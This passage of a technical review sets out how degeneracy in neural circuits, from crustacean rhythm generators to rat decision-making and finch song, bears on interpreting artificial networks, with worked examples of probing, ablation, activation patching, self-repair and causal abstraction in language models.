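A crash shows that two animals differ but not which conductances are responsible, because nobody can measure all the conductances in one animal, whereas in a model they are all known. Onasch and Gjorgjieva simulated pairs of neurons that inhibit each other and fire in turn, an arrangement that underlies rhythms such as breathing and walking. They drew the conductances of 750 neurons at random, and about half of the 281,625 possible pairs could alternate almost exactly half a cycle apart, given suitable synapses. From these they chose 7,690 circuits, altered their conductances step by step, and measured how far the timing drifted. Some circuits kept their timing under a change that ruined it in others. Particular combinations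 of conductances predicted whether a circuit would keep its timing, even when the other conductances were unknown. An experimenter could therefore infer a circuit's hidden properties from its response, at least in this family of models.

Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, tested 100 models of the pyloric circuit. Each had 27 conductances in the neurons' membranes and seven in the synapses. They changed one set or the other by random amounts, a thousand times for each size of change, and counted how often the rhythm persisted. The models differed in how much change they tolerated, but all 100 were more sensitive to changes in the membranes than in the synapses. So a general claim can hold for a whole population of degenerate circuits even when no claim about the value of a particular conductance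 does.

Two mechanisms that behave alike in one extra test may still differ in the next. Cafaro, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes*, simulated a neuron surrounded by fluid whose potassium concentration they could vary. In one comparison at a low concentration, the neuron responded to a pulse of current in the same way under settings A and B, but differently under C. At a higher concentration, it fired the same kind of burst under B and C, but a different kind under A.

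Removing a part can also have different effects in circuits that do the same job. Saini and Narayanan (2025), in *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation*, modelled the dentate gyrus, a part of the brain that turns similar inputs into less similar outputs. They built 20,000 networks that differed only in the strengths of their synapses, and only 47 separated inputs well. When they deleted one type of cell from each of the 47, the size of the effect varied widely. They suggest that this could explain why experimenters have disagreed about what each type of cell does. This variation also means that an ablation result from one network is poor evidence about another, even if the two perform similarly.

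### Rats that solve the same task differently

Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, found differences of this kind in living animals. They trained rats to listen to 1.3 seconds of randomly timed tones, each high or low and played from the left or the right. A cue beforehand indicated whether location or frequency counted. For location, the rat had to turn towards the side that had played more tones. For frequency, it had to turn right if more of the tones were high and left if more were low. The same sounds could therefore require opposite turns, and the rat had to add up the relevant evidence while ignoring the rest.

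Pagan and colleagues recorded from the frontal cortex, where they found a direction in the space of neural activity from which they could predict the rat's choice. Following an old hypothesis, they assumed that activity can rest at any point along this "choice axis", so that its position stores the evidence so far. A tone pushes the activity along the axis, to the side of it, or both. Activity pushed to the side then settles back onto the axis, but possibly at a different point. With only one sideways direction, the tone's final effect on the choice is

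final effect = a + k × b

where a is the immediate push along the axis, b is the sideways push, and k is the share of the sideways push that becomes movement along the axis as the activity settles. (With many neurons, b and k are lists of numbers, but the reasoning is the same.)

To do the task, a rat's brain has to make a tone's final effect larger when the property counts than when it doesn't. It can change a, b or k between the two contexts:

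| What changes | Values when the property counts | Values when it doesn't | Difference at once | Difference after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a = 1, b = 0, k = 1 | a = 0, b = 0, k = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | a = 0, b = 1, k = 1 | a = 0, b = 0, k = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| k | a = 0, b = 1, k = 1 | a = 0, b = 1, k = 0 | 0 | 1 |

Pagan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every network that performs the task uses one or a mixture of these changes. A change in a or b could originate outside the decision-making region, for example in the sensory areas that send it input, while a change in k is a change in the region's own dynamics.

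In an influential earlier study, Valerio Mante and colleagues had argued for k. They trained artificial recurrent networks on a similar task that monkeys had performed, and the networks' averaged activity resembled the monkeys'. Their analysis indicated that the networks changed k, so they proposed that brains do this too. Pagan and colleagues found that the mathematical approximation behind this analysis could not have detected a change in a or b in those networks. They also constructed networks with every mixture of the three changes, and all of them produced averaged activity like that of the animals, so the resemblance was no evidence for k.

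They also trained 1,000 networks of their own, and most of these did rely mainly on k. Training apparently tends to produce a narrow subset of the possible solutions, so finding the same mechanism in many trained networks is weak evidence that an animal uses it.

The table suggests that a better measurement is how the difference between contexts develops after a single tone. The difference appears immediately if *a* changes, but grows from zero if *b* or *k* changes. Because the tones came at random times, Pagan and colleagues could use regression to estimate the response to one tone. They first checked the method on artificial networks whose mechanism they had set. Among seven rats, the difference appeared quickly in some and slowly in others. It could even appear quickly for location and slowly for frequency in the same rat.

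This might have been a by-product with no influence on the rats' decisions, so Pagan and colleagues tested a further prediction. If the difference between contexts takes time to grow, a tone just before the decision should affect the choice about equally whether or not its property counts. If the difference is immediate, context should change the effect of late tones as much as that of early ones. As predicted, the neural and behavioural measures were negatively correlated, with a correlation of −0.73. One measure was calculated from tones in the first half of each trial and the other from tones in the second half, so the match was not an artefact of using the same tones twice.

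The result is strong evidence that the rats differed in how much they relied on a. It can't distinguish b from k, because the measurement gives the same result for both. In Bokulich's terms, the explanation may be how-actually at one level of abstraction and still how-possibly at the next.

### Silencing a region and destroying it

Switching off a brain region can make an animal's song collapse even if that region does not produce the song. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) show this in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. They studied zebra finches, in which a region called Nif sends input to another called HVC. When the researchers injected Nif with muscimol, a drug that quiets neurons, the finches' songs became as variable and unstructured as the babbling of young birds. But when they destroyed Nif permanently, the birds resumed singing two days later, and their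 songs were almost normal.

To find out what happened in between, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC dropped at once, and some of the first songs afterwards were badly degraded. HVC's resting activity recovered over several hours, and by the second day the song had returned to its previous form. Relearning is unlikely, because the birds in the earlier experiment recovered their individual songs without singing in the meantime. Otchy and colleagues propose that HVC generates the timing of the song but depends on a certain level of input from Nif, and that its neurons adjust when this input disappears. In a simulated chain of neurons, removing the input made activity die out partway along, and letting the neurons become more excitable restored it.

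They found the same contrast in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Injecting muscimol into the motor cortex severely disrupted the skill. One of these rats later had its motor cortex destroyed, and ten days after the operation it performed as well as before.

Silencing Nif should spoil the song whether Nif produces it or HVC produces it but needs Nif's input to function normally, so the silencing experiment alone doesn't favour either hypothesis. The song's recovery after permanent damage to Nif favours the hypothesis that HVC produces it. The effect on the song also depends on the type of disturbance. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, 200-millisecond flashes of light aimed at Nif's connections in HVC did not measurably disrupt the song of four birds, although similar stimulation altered HVC's activity under anaesthesia.

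Recovery after brain damage can also mislead researchers. Two regions of the primate brain, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, connect directly to the circuits that move the eyes. *Methods matter*, a review of silencing and lesion techniques, reports that destroying either region impairs eye movements only temporarily, while destroying both does lasting harm. A researcher who tested only one region at a time might conclude that neither is important.

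A return to normal behaviour also does not mean that the original mechanism is back. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that permanently muting many inhibitory neurons in HVC disrupted birds' song for 30 to 90 days. The song then returned to nearly its original form, although some of the activity in HVC stayed abnormal.

### Choosing which part to silence

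A well-chosen set of interventions can decide between organisations that a single one leaves open. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has already chosen, neurons on both sides of its premotor cortex hold the plan. The two sides might each keep a copy without exchanging information. They might each be able to restore the other's copy. Or some third region might hold the plan and supply both. These arrangements make different predictions about whether the plan will return to a silenced area once the silencing stops:

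| Arrangement | After silencing one side | After silencing both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | Plan doesn't return | Plan doesn't return |
| Each side can restore the other | Plan returns | Plan doesn't return |
| A third region supplies both | Plan returns | Plan returns |

In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) found that the activity specific to the coming movement quickly returned after they silenced one side, but not after they silenced both. Only mutual restoration predicts both results. When they cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two hemispheres, each side could still maintain the plan by itself, so the two sides are not halves of a single loop.

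Researchers have used stimulation in the same way to test why activity in this part of the cortex climbs steadily while the mouse waits. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of models of movement, lists three explanations: the activity may drift along a line of stable points, settle towards a single stable point, or follow a stable point that outside input is moving. On a line of stable points, activity would stay wherever an experimenter pushed it. Instead, it either returned quickly to its earlier course or switched to the opposite choice, which suggests that outside input was moving a stable point. The framework of Pagan and colleagues assumes a line of stable points for a different task in rats, so it would be useful to try the same kind of push in those animals.

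### What carries over to artificial networks

Many of the difficulties in these experiments come from limited access. Pagan and colleagues couldn't observe k in a rat, but they could calculate it from an artificial network's weights. They also needed thousands of noisy trials to estimate the response to one tone. With an artificial network, a researcher can run the same input with and without the tone and subtract the activations. Changes to the network can also be undone, so a researcher could test every pair of components in a small network for the kind of backup that the two eye-movement regions provide.

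Better access doesn't guarantee the right interpretation. Mante and colleagues had every weight and activation of their trained networks but still missed two of the three possible changes because of the approximation they chose.

The problem with silencing Nif also applies to artificial networks. If a researcher sets a component's activation to zero, later layers may receive a combination of values that never occurred in training, and their output may deteriorate even if the component did nothing specific to the task. Biologists have the advantage of being able to wait and see whether the animal recovers. The compensation by later components that Hu and colleagues describe happens within a single run, and a network with fixed weights does not recover further over time.

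Biologists also know more in advance about the parts of the systems they study. Prinz and colleagues varied a few known kinds of conductance within realistic ranges, but language models have no agreed list of parts, so researchers have to propose features before they can test them. An animal's circuits must also keep working through changes in temperature and body chemistry, and natural selection removes many that don't. Training shapes a network only through the training examples, so a mechanism that fails on all other inputs can survive, which leaves researchers more possible mechanisms to rule out.

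Unlike a lobster, an artificial network can have exact copies. An explanation that is correct for one copy is correct for all the others, as long as nobody trains them further. But it may not be correct for a second network trained from different random weights, even if the two perform equally well.

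## What probing, ablation and patching can establish

Researchers can read and change any activation in an artificial network, but reading an activation supports weaker conclusions than changing it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use Judea Pearl's "causal ladder" to match claims about networks to the evidence for them. The lowest rung, association, concerns whether A correlates with B. The second, intervention, concerns whether changing A changes B. The highest, counterfactuals, concerns whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one.

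### Three claims about refusal

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the ladder with a language model that refuses harmful requests but sometimes complies with a "jailbreak", a prompt written to get around the refusal.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at some layer predict refusal? | Refusal can be read from that layer | Whether the layer helps to produce refusal |
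| Intervention | Does replacing those activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening there changes refusal in the conditions tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On a jailbreak that worked, what change to the activations would have caused refusal? | That change would have caused refusal on this occasion | Whether it would do so on other prompts |

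Each row has a different estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if we knew it exactly. The first row's estimand is how well the activations predict refusal, and the second's is the change in the refusal rate. A researcher who measures the first and reports it as the second has answered the wrong question.

Even when a test measures the right quantity, several explanations may fit the result. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available tests can't distinguish. Judged by their outputs, the lookup table and the digit-summing program belong to the same class until someone tries a number like 117. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example about refusal. A model might refuse a request because the request is toxic, or because it mentions a demographic group, as toxic requests often do. If every toxic prompt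 in the test mentions a group and no harmless prompt does, patching activations between them won't show which property causes the refusal, because the patch carries both. Testing harmless prompts that mention a group would distinguish the two explanations.

The third rung, counterfactuals, is easier to reach with networks than with people. Nobody can go back and give a patient the other drug, but a researcher can rerun a prompt with one activation changed and everything else the same. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching still falls short, because a counterfactual requires a model of how the underlying variables interact. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat the network's own calculation as such a model, with the prompt as its only outside input. That seems right for claims about activations, since the rerun gives exactly the output the network would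 have produced. But to show that a model would have refused if it had classified the request as harmful, a researcher first has to establish which activations amount to that classification.

Papers often word their claims more strongly than their methods support. Joshi and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, compare wording with method for claims from 50 interpretability papers. In 53.5% of 185 claims, the wording could suggest more than the method supports. A typical example is saying that a model "encodes" a property when researchers have only read that property from activations. The figure drops to 47.0% if one allows conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Seven models that classified the same claims agreed only moderately, and the study assessed wording, not whether the findings were correct.

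### Reading information with a probe

To train a probe for refusal, a researcher runs the model on many prompts, saves the activations at one layer, and labels each prompt by whether the model refused. The probe is usually a simple formula:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the vector of activations, w · a is a weighted sum of them, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for refusals and close to 0 for the rest. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new prompts.

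A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present in the network's activations, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of it. A probe on the digit-summing network could detect with perfect accuracy whether the digits add up to more than 13, because one activation is the total, even though the network never makes that comparison.

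*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes this happening in trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, as they processed sequences of nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth, a distance, and the bracket at the top of the stack (the most recent one still open) from the activations. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the attention connection to the top bracket made performance collapse.

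The same gap appears in larger models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes a probe that detects whether a statement is true and breaks its direction down into features from a sparse autoencoder. Ablating the features that best matched the probe's direction seldom changed the model's behaviour. When the selection also took into account how active each feature was, ablation flipped the behaviour nearly three times as often, but still in only 17.6% of cases.

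A probe can also fail to find information that the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count objects in pictures. In the middle layers, patching the tokens covering the objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those tokens, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

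To test whether a network uses what a probe can read, researchers can remove the information and rerun the network. If w has length 1, they replace the activations a with

a′ = a − (w · a)w

For example, if w is (0.6, 0.8) and a is (5, 10), then w · a is 11 and a′ is (−1.6, 1.2). The weighted sum is now 0 for every input, so this probe can no longer tell inputs apart. The researchers then train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat until no such probe works. If the network now performs worse, it was probably using the information, although the removed directions may also have carried other information.

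Millière and Buckner describe a more specific prediction, made by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues in 2021. Ravfogel's team tested whether BERT, an early language model, uses the boundaries of relative clauses to make verbs agree with their subjects. They edited the activations for a missing verb to indicate wrongly that it was inside a relative clause, and then edited them in the opposite direction. If BERT uses the boundaries, the first edit should cause more agreement errors and the second fewer, whereas both should increase errors if the edits merely damage the network. Millière and Buckner take the results to confirm that the information about clause boundaries has a causal effect.

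### One patching run, step by step

Researchers can measure the effect of activation patching more finely than by checking whether the answer changes. Millière and Buckner's example uses the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. Researchers can track how patching changes the margin, which is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Berlin".

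Suppose the margin is 3 on the France prompt and −4 on the Germany prompt. The researcher saves the output of one attention head from the France run, reruns the Germany prompt with that output in place of the head's own, and gets a margin of 1. The patch has moved the margin by 5 out of a possible 7, or 71% of the way. Mueller and colleagues write this as an indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

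Here m is the margin, x is the Germany prompt, z is the head, z₁ is its normal value and z₂ is the replacement. The indirect effect is −4 − 1 = −5, and it is negative because the patch raised the margin.

This result shows that the head's output is sufficient for "Paris" on this prompt, because supplying it produces the answer in a run that otherwise gives "Berlin". A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. To test this, the researcher patches the head's output from the Germany run into the France run, or ablates the head. If the margin on the France prompt drops only from 3 to 2, the model still answers "Paris", so the head is sufficient but not necessary.

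*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tests whole circuits in two ways. It replaces everything outside the circuit with average values to see whether the circuit can do the task alone, and it ablates parts of the circuit to see whether performance breaks down. Joshi and colleagues endorse an earlier recommendation by Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda to run both kinds of test. Even if a circuit passes both, a different circuit might pass too.

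### When neither path looks necessary

Necessity tests can miss a component that produces the entire output. For example, a network might have an input x of 1 and three components. A writes x, B writes max(0, x − A), and C always writes 0. The output is the sum of what they write.

| Removed | A writes | B writes | C writes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
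| B | 1 | – | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| A and B | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | – | 1 | – | 1 |

Suppose component A produces the entire output of an intact network, but component B takes over when A is removed. Removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, while removing both reduces it to 0. Mueller and colleagues quote the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 definition of causal dependence, which requires that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. By that definition, the output doesn't depend on A.

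Removing one component at a time also can't distinguish B, the backup, from C, which does nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no score based on a component's activation, its local influence on the output and the effect of removing it alone can always make this distinction. The paper's solution is to measure each component's effect both in the intact network and after removing the main path. B's effect increases from 0 to 1, while C's stays at 0.

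One ablation experiment used GPT-2 small, an early language model, with prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three attention heads that help write the correct name, and eight backups. Ablating the three main heads changed the margin between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

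Gong and colleagues then ranked heads by how much their effect grew after the main three were removed. They scored the ranking by how often it placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing scores 0.5. Their ranking scored 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the score averaged 0.40, so the method depends on identifying the right main heads first.

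In the toy network, removing A while holding B at its original value of 0 brings the output down to 0, which reveals A's role. Gong and colleagues did the same in GPT-2, removing the main three heads while holding the recovered heads at their original outputs, and the margin dropped sharply. This method is a better test of what produces the normal behaviour than simple ablation, because it prevents the rest of the network from compensating.

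This kind of redundancy is common enough to affect how people should read a circuit diagram. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes further training that concentrates a behaviour in a smaller circuit. On the same name-completion task, only 15% of the connections in these circuits mattered individually. Cutting all of them reduced accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random connections left it at 0.98.

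### Why other components compensate

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues described it between the layers of Chinchilla 7B, a language model, and named it the Hydra effect. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied it more systematically in 2024. They traced part of it to a step that rescales activations to a standard size, so that removing one contribution can amplify the others, and another part to a few neurons that normally counteract the ablated head's output and do so less when it is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

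Ahmad and colleagues disagree. In their view, nothing switches on when a component is ablated. Some later components always push against the earlier one, and ablating the earlier one releases that push. They tested this on four language models that had to judge statements true or false. For each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the signal for the verdict, and varied the strength of that signal, λ. At 1 it has its normal value, at 0 it doesn't distinguish true from false, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite verdict. The contribution of a later component r should then follow a straight line:

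E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A component with a negative slope γ_r is a "counterweight". Its support for the verdict increases as the signal weakens.

The toy network shows why intermediate strengths were needed. B writes max(0, 1 − A), so it writes 0.5 when A is at half strength. A different backup might write nothing until A falls below 0.25 and then write 1, so it would write nothing at half strength. The two would produce identical rows in the table above, because ordinary ablation only compares A at full strength with A removed.

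Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues had held back results at intermediate strengths, and the fitted lines predicted them, usually to within about 9% of the component's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those models, though other smooth curves might fit as well. In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Calling those heads "dormant" may still be accurate if it only means that their net effect is small in the intact model, as B's is.

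This may not explain self-repair in general, since most of the evidence comes from one task. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten attention heads, one after another, from the language model Pythia-410M. The backup heads contributed more as the removals continued, while another group of heads gradually stopped suppressing the answer. The backup heads barely responded when the experimenters removed only the ten heads' direct input to them, so the change must reach them by another route.

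### What to put in a component's place

Ablation replaces a component's value with another, and the choice of replacement can decide the result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the usual options: zero, the component's average value, its value on a contrasting input (resampling), or a constant chosen to do the least harm. Researchers can also add random noise to the input. There is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a given component.

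Ahmad and colleagues' scale makes the problem concrete. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its opposite, then replacing it with v sets the signal to

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

where m is halfway between a and a′. Suppose the activation is 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false counterpart. Replacing it with 4 gives λ = 0, which removes the difference between them. Replacing it with 0 gives λ = −4, which is far beyond the value for the false statement. For a neuron with activations of 1 and −1, however, zero is exactly neutral. Averages have a similar problem. If the neuron's average is 4 but a particular pair of statements gives 4.9 and 4.7, replacing 4.9 with the average gives λ = −8.

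Joseph Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that circuit scores are sensitive to such choices, and newer measurements support this. *Circuit Condensation* used resampling for its main results. When its circuits for completing code documentation were tested with everything else set to average values, two scored 0.00 and another scored 0.92. Makou and colleagues found that circuits kept between 14% and 68% accuracy with average values, while with zeros the larger models failed almost completely. Under resampling, their circuits also seemed to work slightly better on the kind of input they came from. This advantage was not statistically significant with averages and vanished with zeros, so Makou and colleagues attribute it to the resampled values rather than to real specialisation.

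Some ablation results hold across different choices of replacement value. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that has to answer each addition problem with the sum plus one. Ablating certain attention heads reduced its accuracy on this task to 0% and raised its accuracy at ordinary addition to 100%, whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zero, an average or a value specific to the input. The effect is also specific, because the model did a different task correctly instead of failing at both.

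### States the network never enters

Even a successful intervention may work through a path that the network doesn't normally use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a small example. Four activations, h₁ to h₄, feed three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

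unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs "A" if the three units add up to more than 0. Each class has two natural inputs. To turn a B into an A, the experimenter adds the difference between the average A and the average B, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
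| First B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, changed: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, changed: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both changed inputs now give "A", so the intervention seems to have worked. But the first does so entirely through unit 3, which is never active on a natural input.

Grant and colleagues show that several common interventions push activations outside their natural range of combinations. This can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) found that distance from the nearest natural activation is a poor guide to which interventions to distrust. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, and Liu and Chen could turn them off to see which interventions depended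 on them. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", two common distance measures did worse than guessing at identifying those interventions. Successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than those that didn't.

A better check was to rerun the intervention while keeping later units within the ranges they have on natural inputs with the same answer. If the effect disappears, it depended on unusual activity. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions failed this check. But the check often missed planted pathways that combined ordinary values in an unusual way. In Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen used an algorithm to search for directions to patch, excluding those known to matter. On one task, about 30% of the successful interventions it found failed the check. The risk of relying on unusual activity therefore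 seems greatest for methods that search for an effect, because the search can succeed through any route that produces the desired output.

### From causal relevance to role and organisation

An intervention that avoids all these problems can show that a component matters, which Hu and colleagues call causal relevance. Testing the component's causal role, meaning what it does, requires an experiment whose result would differ depending on the role.

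For example, ablating a head in the "Mary and John" prompt might reduce the margin between the two names. At least three roles would explain that, but they differ in what should happen to each name's score relative to other names, and to performance elsewhere:

| Possible role | Mary's score | John's score | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the correct name | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
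| Lowers the repeated name | Unchanged | Rises | Unchanged |
| Supplies activity that later layers need | Falls most | Falls less | Worse |

The last role resembles that of the songbird brain region Nif. Suddenly silencing Nif disrupts the song, even though Nif doesn't produce it. If the results favour the first role, the head might pass on the name itself or only its position in the sentence. To find out which, a researcher could patch the head's output from "Tom and Anna went to the store; Tom gave a drink to" into the prompt about Mary and John. Anna's score should rise if the output carries the name, whereas John's should rise if it carries the position, because his is the second name in that prompt.

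We can know what role each component plays without knowing how the components are organised. One head might detect that John's name occurs twice and pass this to a second head, which writes "Mary", or both might influence the output separately. If the heads work in sequence, changing the first should change the second's activation, and holding the second at its original value should block the effect on the output. If they work separately, changing the first should affect the output even when the second is held fixed. The mouse experiments used the same strategy when they compared silencing one side of the brain with silencing both.

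Hu and colleagues also treat the choice of which parts to use in an explanation as a hypothesis. A method that examines single neurons will tend to produce explanations in terms of single neurons, even if the network uses patterns spread over many. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, researchers could still read task variables from population activity after excluding the neurons individually selective for them. Researchers should therefore check whether an explanation at a neighbouring level does better, and which parts of the explanation hold in other networks. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the attention heads that carried it out changed. A claim about the sequence of roles may then hold for a new model, but researchers have to find the heads again.

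## Matching a network to a hypothesised algorithm

When researchers propose that a network implements an algorithm, they make claims about which intermediate values the network computes, where it stores them, and how each affects the next. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing these claims together. Researchers write down the algorithm, specify which activations correspond to each of its variables, and check whether changing those activations has the same effect as changing the variables in the algorithm.

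### Two routes to the same result

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it computes S = a + b and then S + c. To test this, the researcher needs a map, τ, that converts the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. A variable can correspond to several units. In an example from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), one unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). The map translates the pair of activations as "same" if they are equal, which happens only when x₁ = x₂.

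The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(L with change i)) = Run(H with change ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network's activations, and ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm's variables. On the left, the researcher changes the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the change and runs the algorithm. Both procedures must give the same values for every change considered.

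This is a stricter requirement than matching outputs. An algorithm that computes b + c and then adds a gives the same totals on all inputs, but responds differently when someone changes its intermediate value. But an explanation can meet the requirement without being useful. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is a valid interpretation of itself.

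### One interchange by hand

The usual change is an interchange intervention, which combines activation patching in the network with a matching swap in the algorithm. Suppose the base input is a = 1, b = 2, c = 5, which totals 8, and the source input is a = 4, b = 5, c = 1, which totals 10. In the algorithm, S is 1 + 2 = 3 on the base and 4 + 5 = 9 on the source. Replacing the 3 with the 9 in the base run gives 9 + 5 = 14.

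Now suppose the researcher thinks that a particular unit holds S. They patch its activation from the source run into the base run, and the output depends on what the unit really holds:

| What the unit holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 14 |
| b + c | 7 |
| a alone | 11 |
| The total | 10 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 8 |

A single swap can therefore distinguish between five hypotheses that agree on every ordinary input, but it can't show how the network arrived at a + b. A network that looks up the sum in a table and one that adds the two numbers would both output 14, so a researcher would have to intervene earlier in the network to distinguish them.

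Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (1/K) Σ 1[f(xₖ; h ← h(sₖ)) = g(xₖ; S ← S(sₖ))]

Each of the K input pairs has a base xₖ and a source sₖ. The network's output is f, the algorithm's output is g, h is the set of activations that supposedly holds S, and the arrow means "set to". The bracket equals 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Millière and Buckner explain that an IIA of 100% means the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and a lower score means it does so approximately.

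The score depends on which pairs of inputs are used. If a + b is the same in both inputs, the algorithm predicts no change, so a unit that has no effect on the output will pass. On a yes-or-no task, guessing gets about half the swaps right if the two answers are equally common. An IIA of 60% could therefore be a strong result or nearly meaningless, depending on the pairs and the task.

### Searching for a variable spread over several units

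A network may not keep S in any single unit. Suppose a layer has two units that hold mixtures:

u₁ = 0.6S + 0.8c

u₂ = −0.8S + 0.6c

and the next layer outputs 1.4u₁ − 0.2u₂, which equals S + c. The activations are (5.8, 0.6) on the base and (6.2, −6.6) on the source. Copying u₁ across gives 8.56 and copying u₂ gives 9.44, so neither swap produces the predicted 14.

But the weighted sum 0.6u₁ − 0.8u₂ equals S exactly. The researcher can therefore swap only the part of the activations that lies along the direction v = (0.6, −0.8):

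h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base)v

The expression in brackets is 9 − 3 = 6, so the new activations are (5.8, 0.6) + 6 × (0.6, −0.8) = (9.4, −4.2). The output is now 14.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training. It starts with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations, swaps one or more of the rotated coordinates, and compares the network's output with the algorithm's. It then adjusts the rotation to reduce the disagreement and repeats this over many pairs of inputs, keeping the network's weights fixed. The researcher calculates the IIA on new pairs. The researcher also chooses the layer, and *PLOT* (2026) notes that finding the right place can mean fitting and testing alignments at many sites.

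This search helped on a task called hierarchical equality, in which the network sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the relation in one pair, same or different, matches the relation in the other. The proposed algorithm judges each pair and then compares the judgements. Geiger and colleagues report that they matched this algorithm to the network after rotating a layer, whereas earlier experiments had failed to match it to sets of individual units.

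DAS can also rule out an algorithm. In the two-unit layer above, no direction will work for b + c, because the layer holds only a + b and c, which don't determine b. In a large network, failure is harder to interpret, since the variable might be in another layer or DAS training might have stopped at a poor solution.

### Resampling what should not matter

Interchange interventions change something that should matter if the hypothesis is correct, then check for the predicted effect. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead changes what should be irrelevant and checks that the network's behaviour persists. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes causal scrubbing as testing hypotheses through "behavior-preserving resampling interventions".

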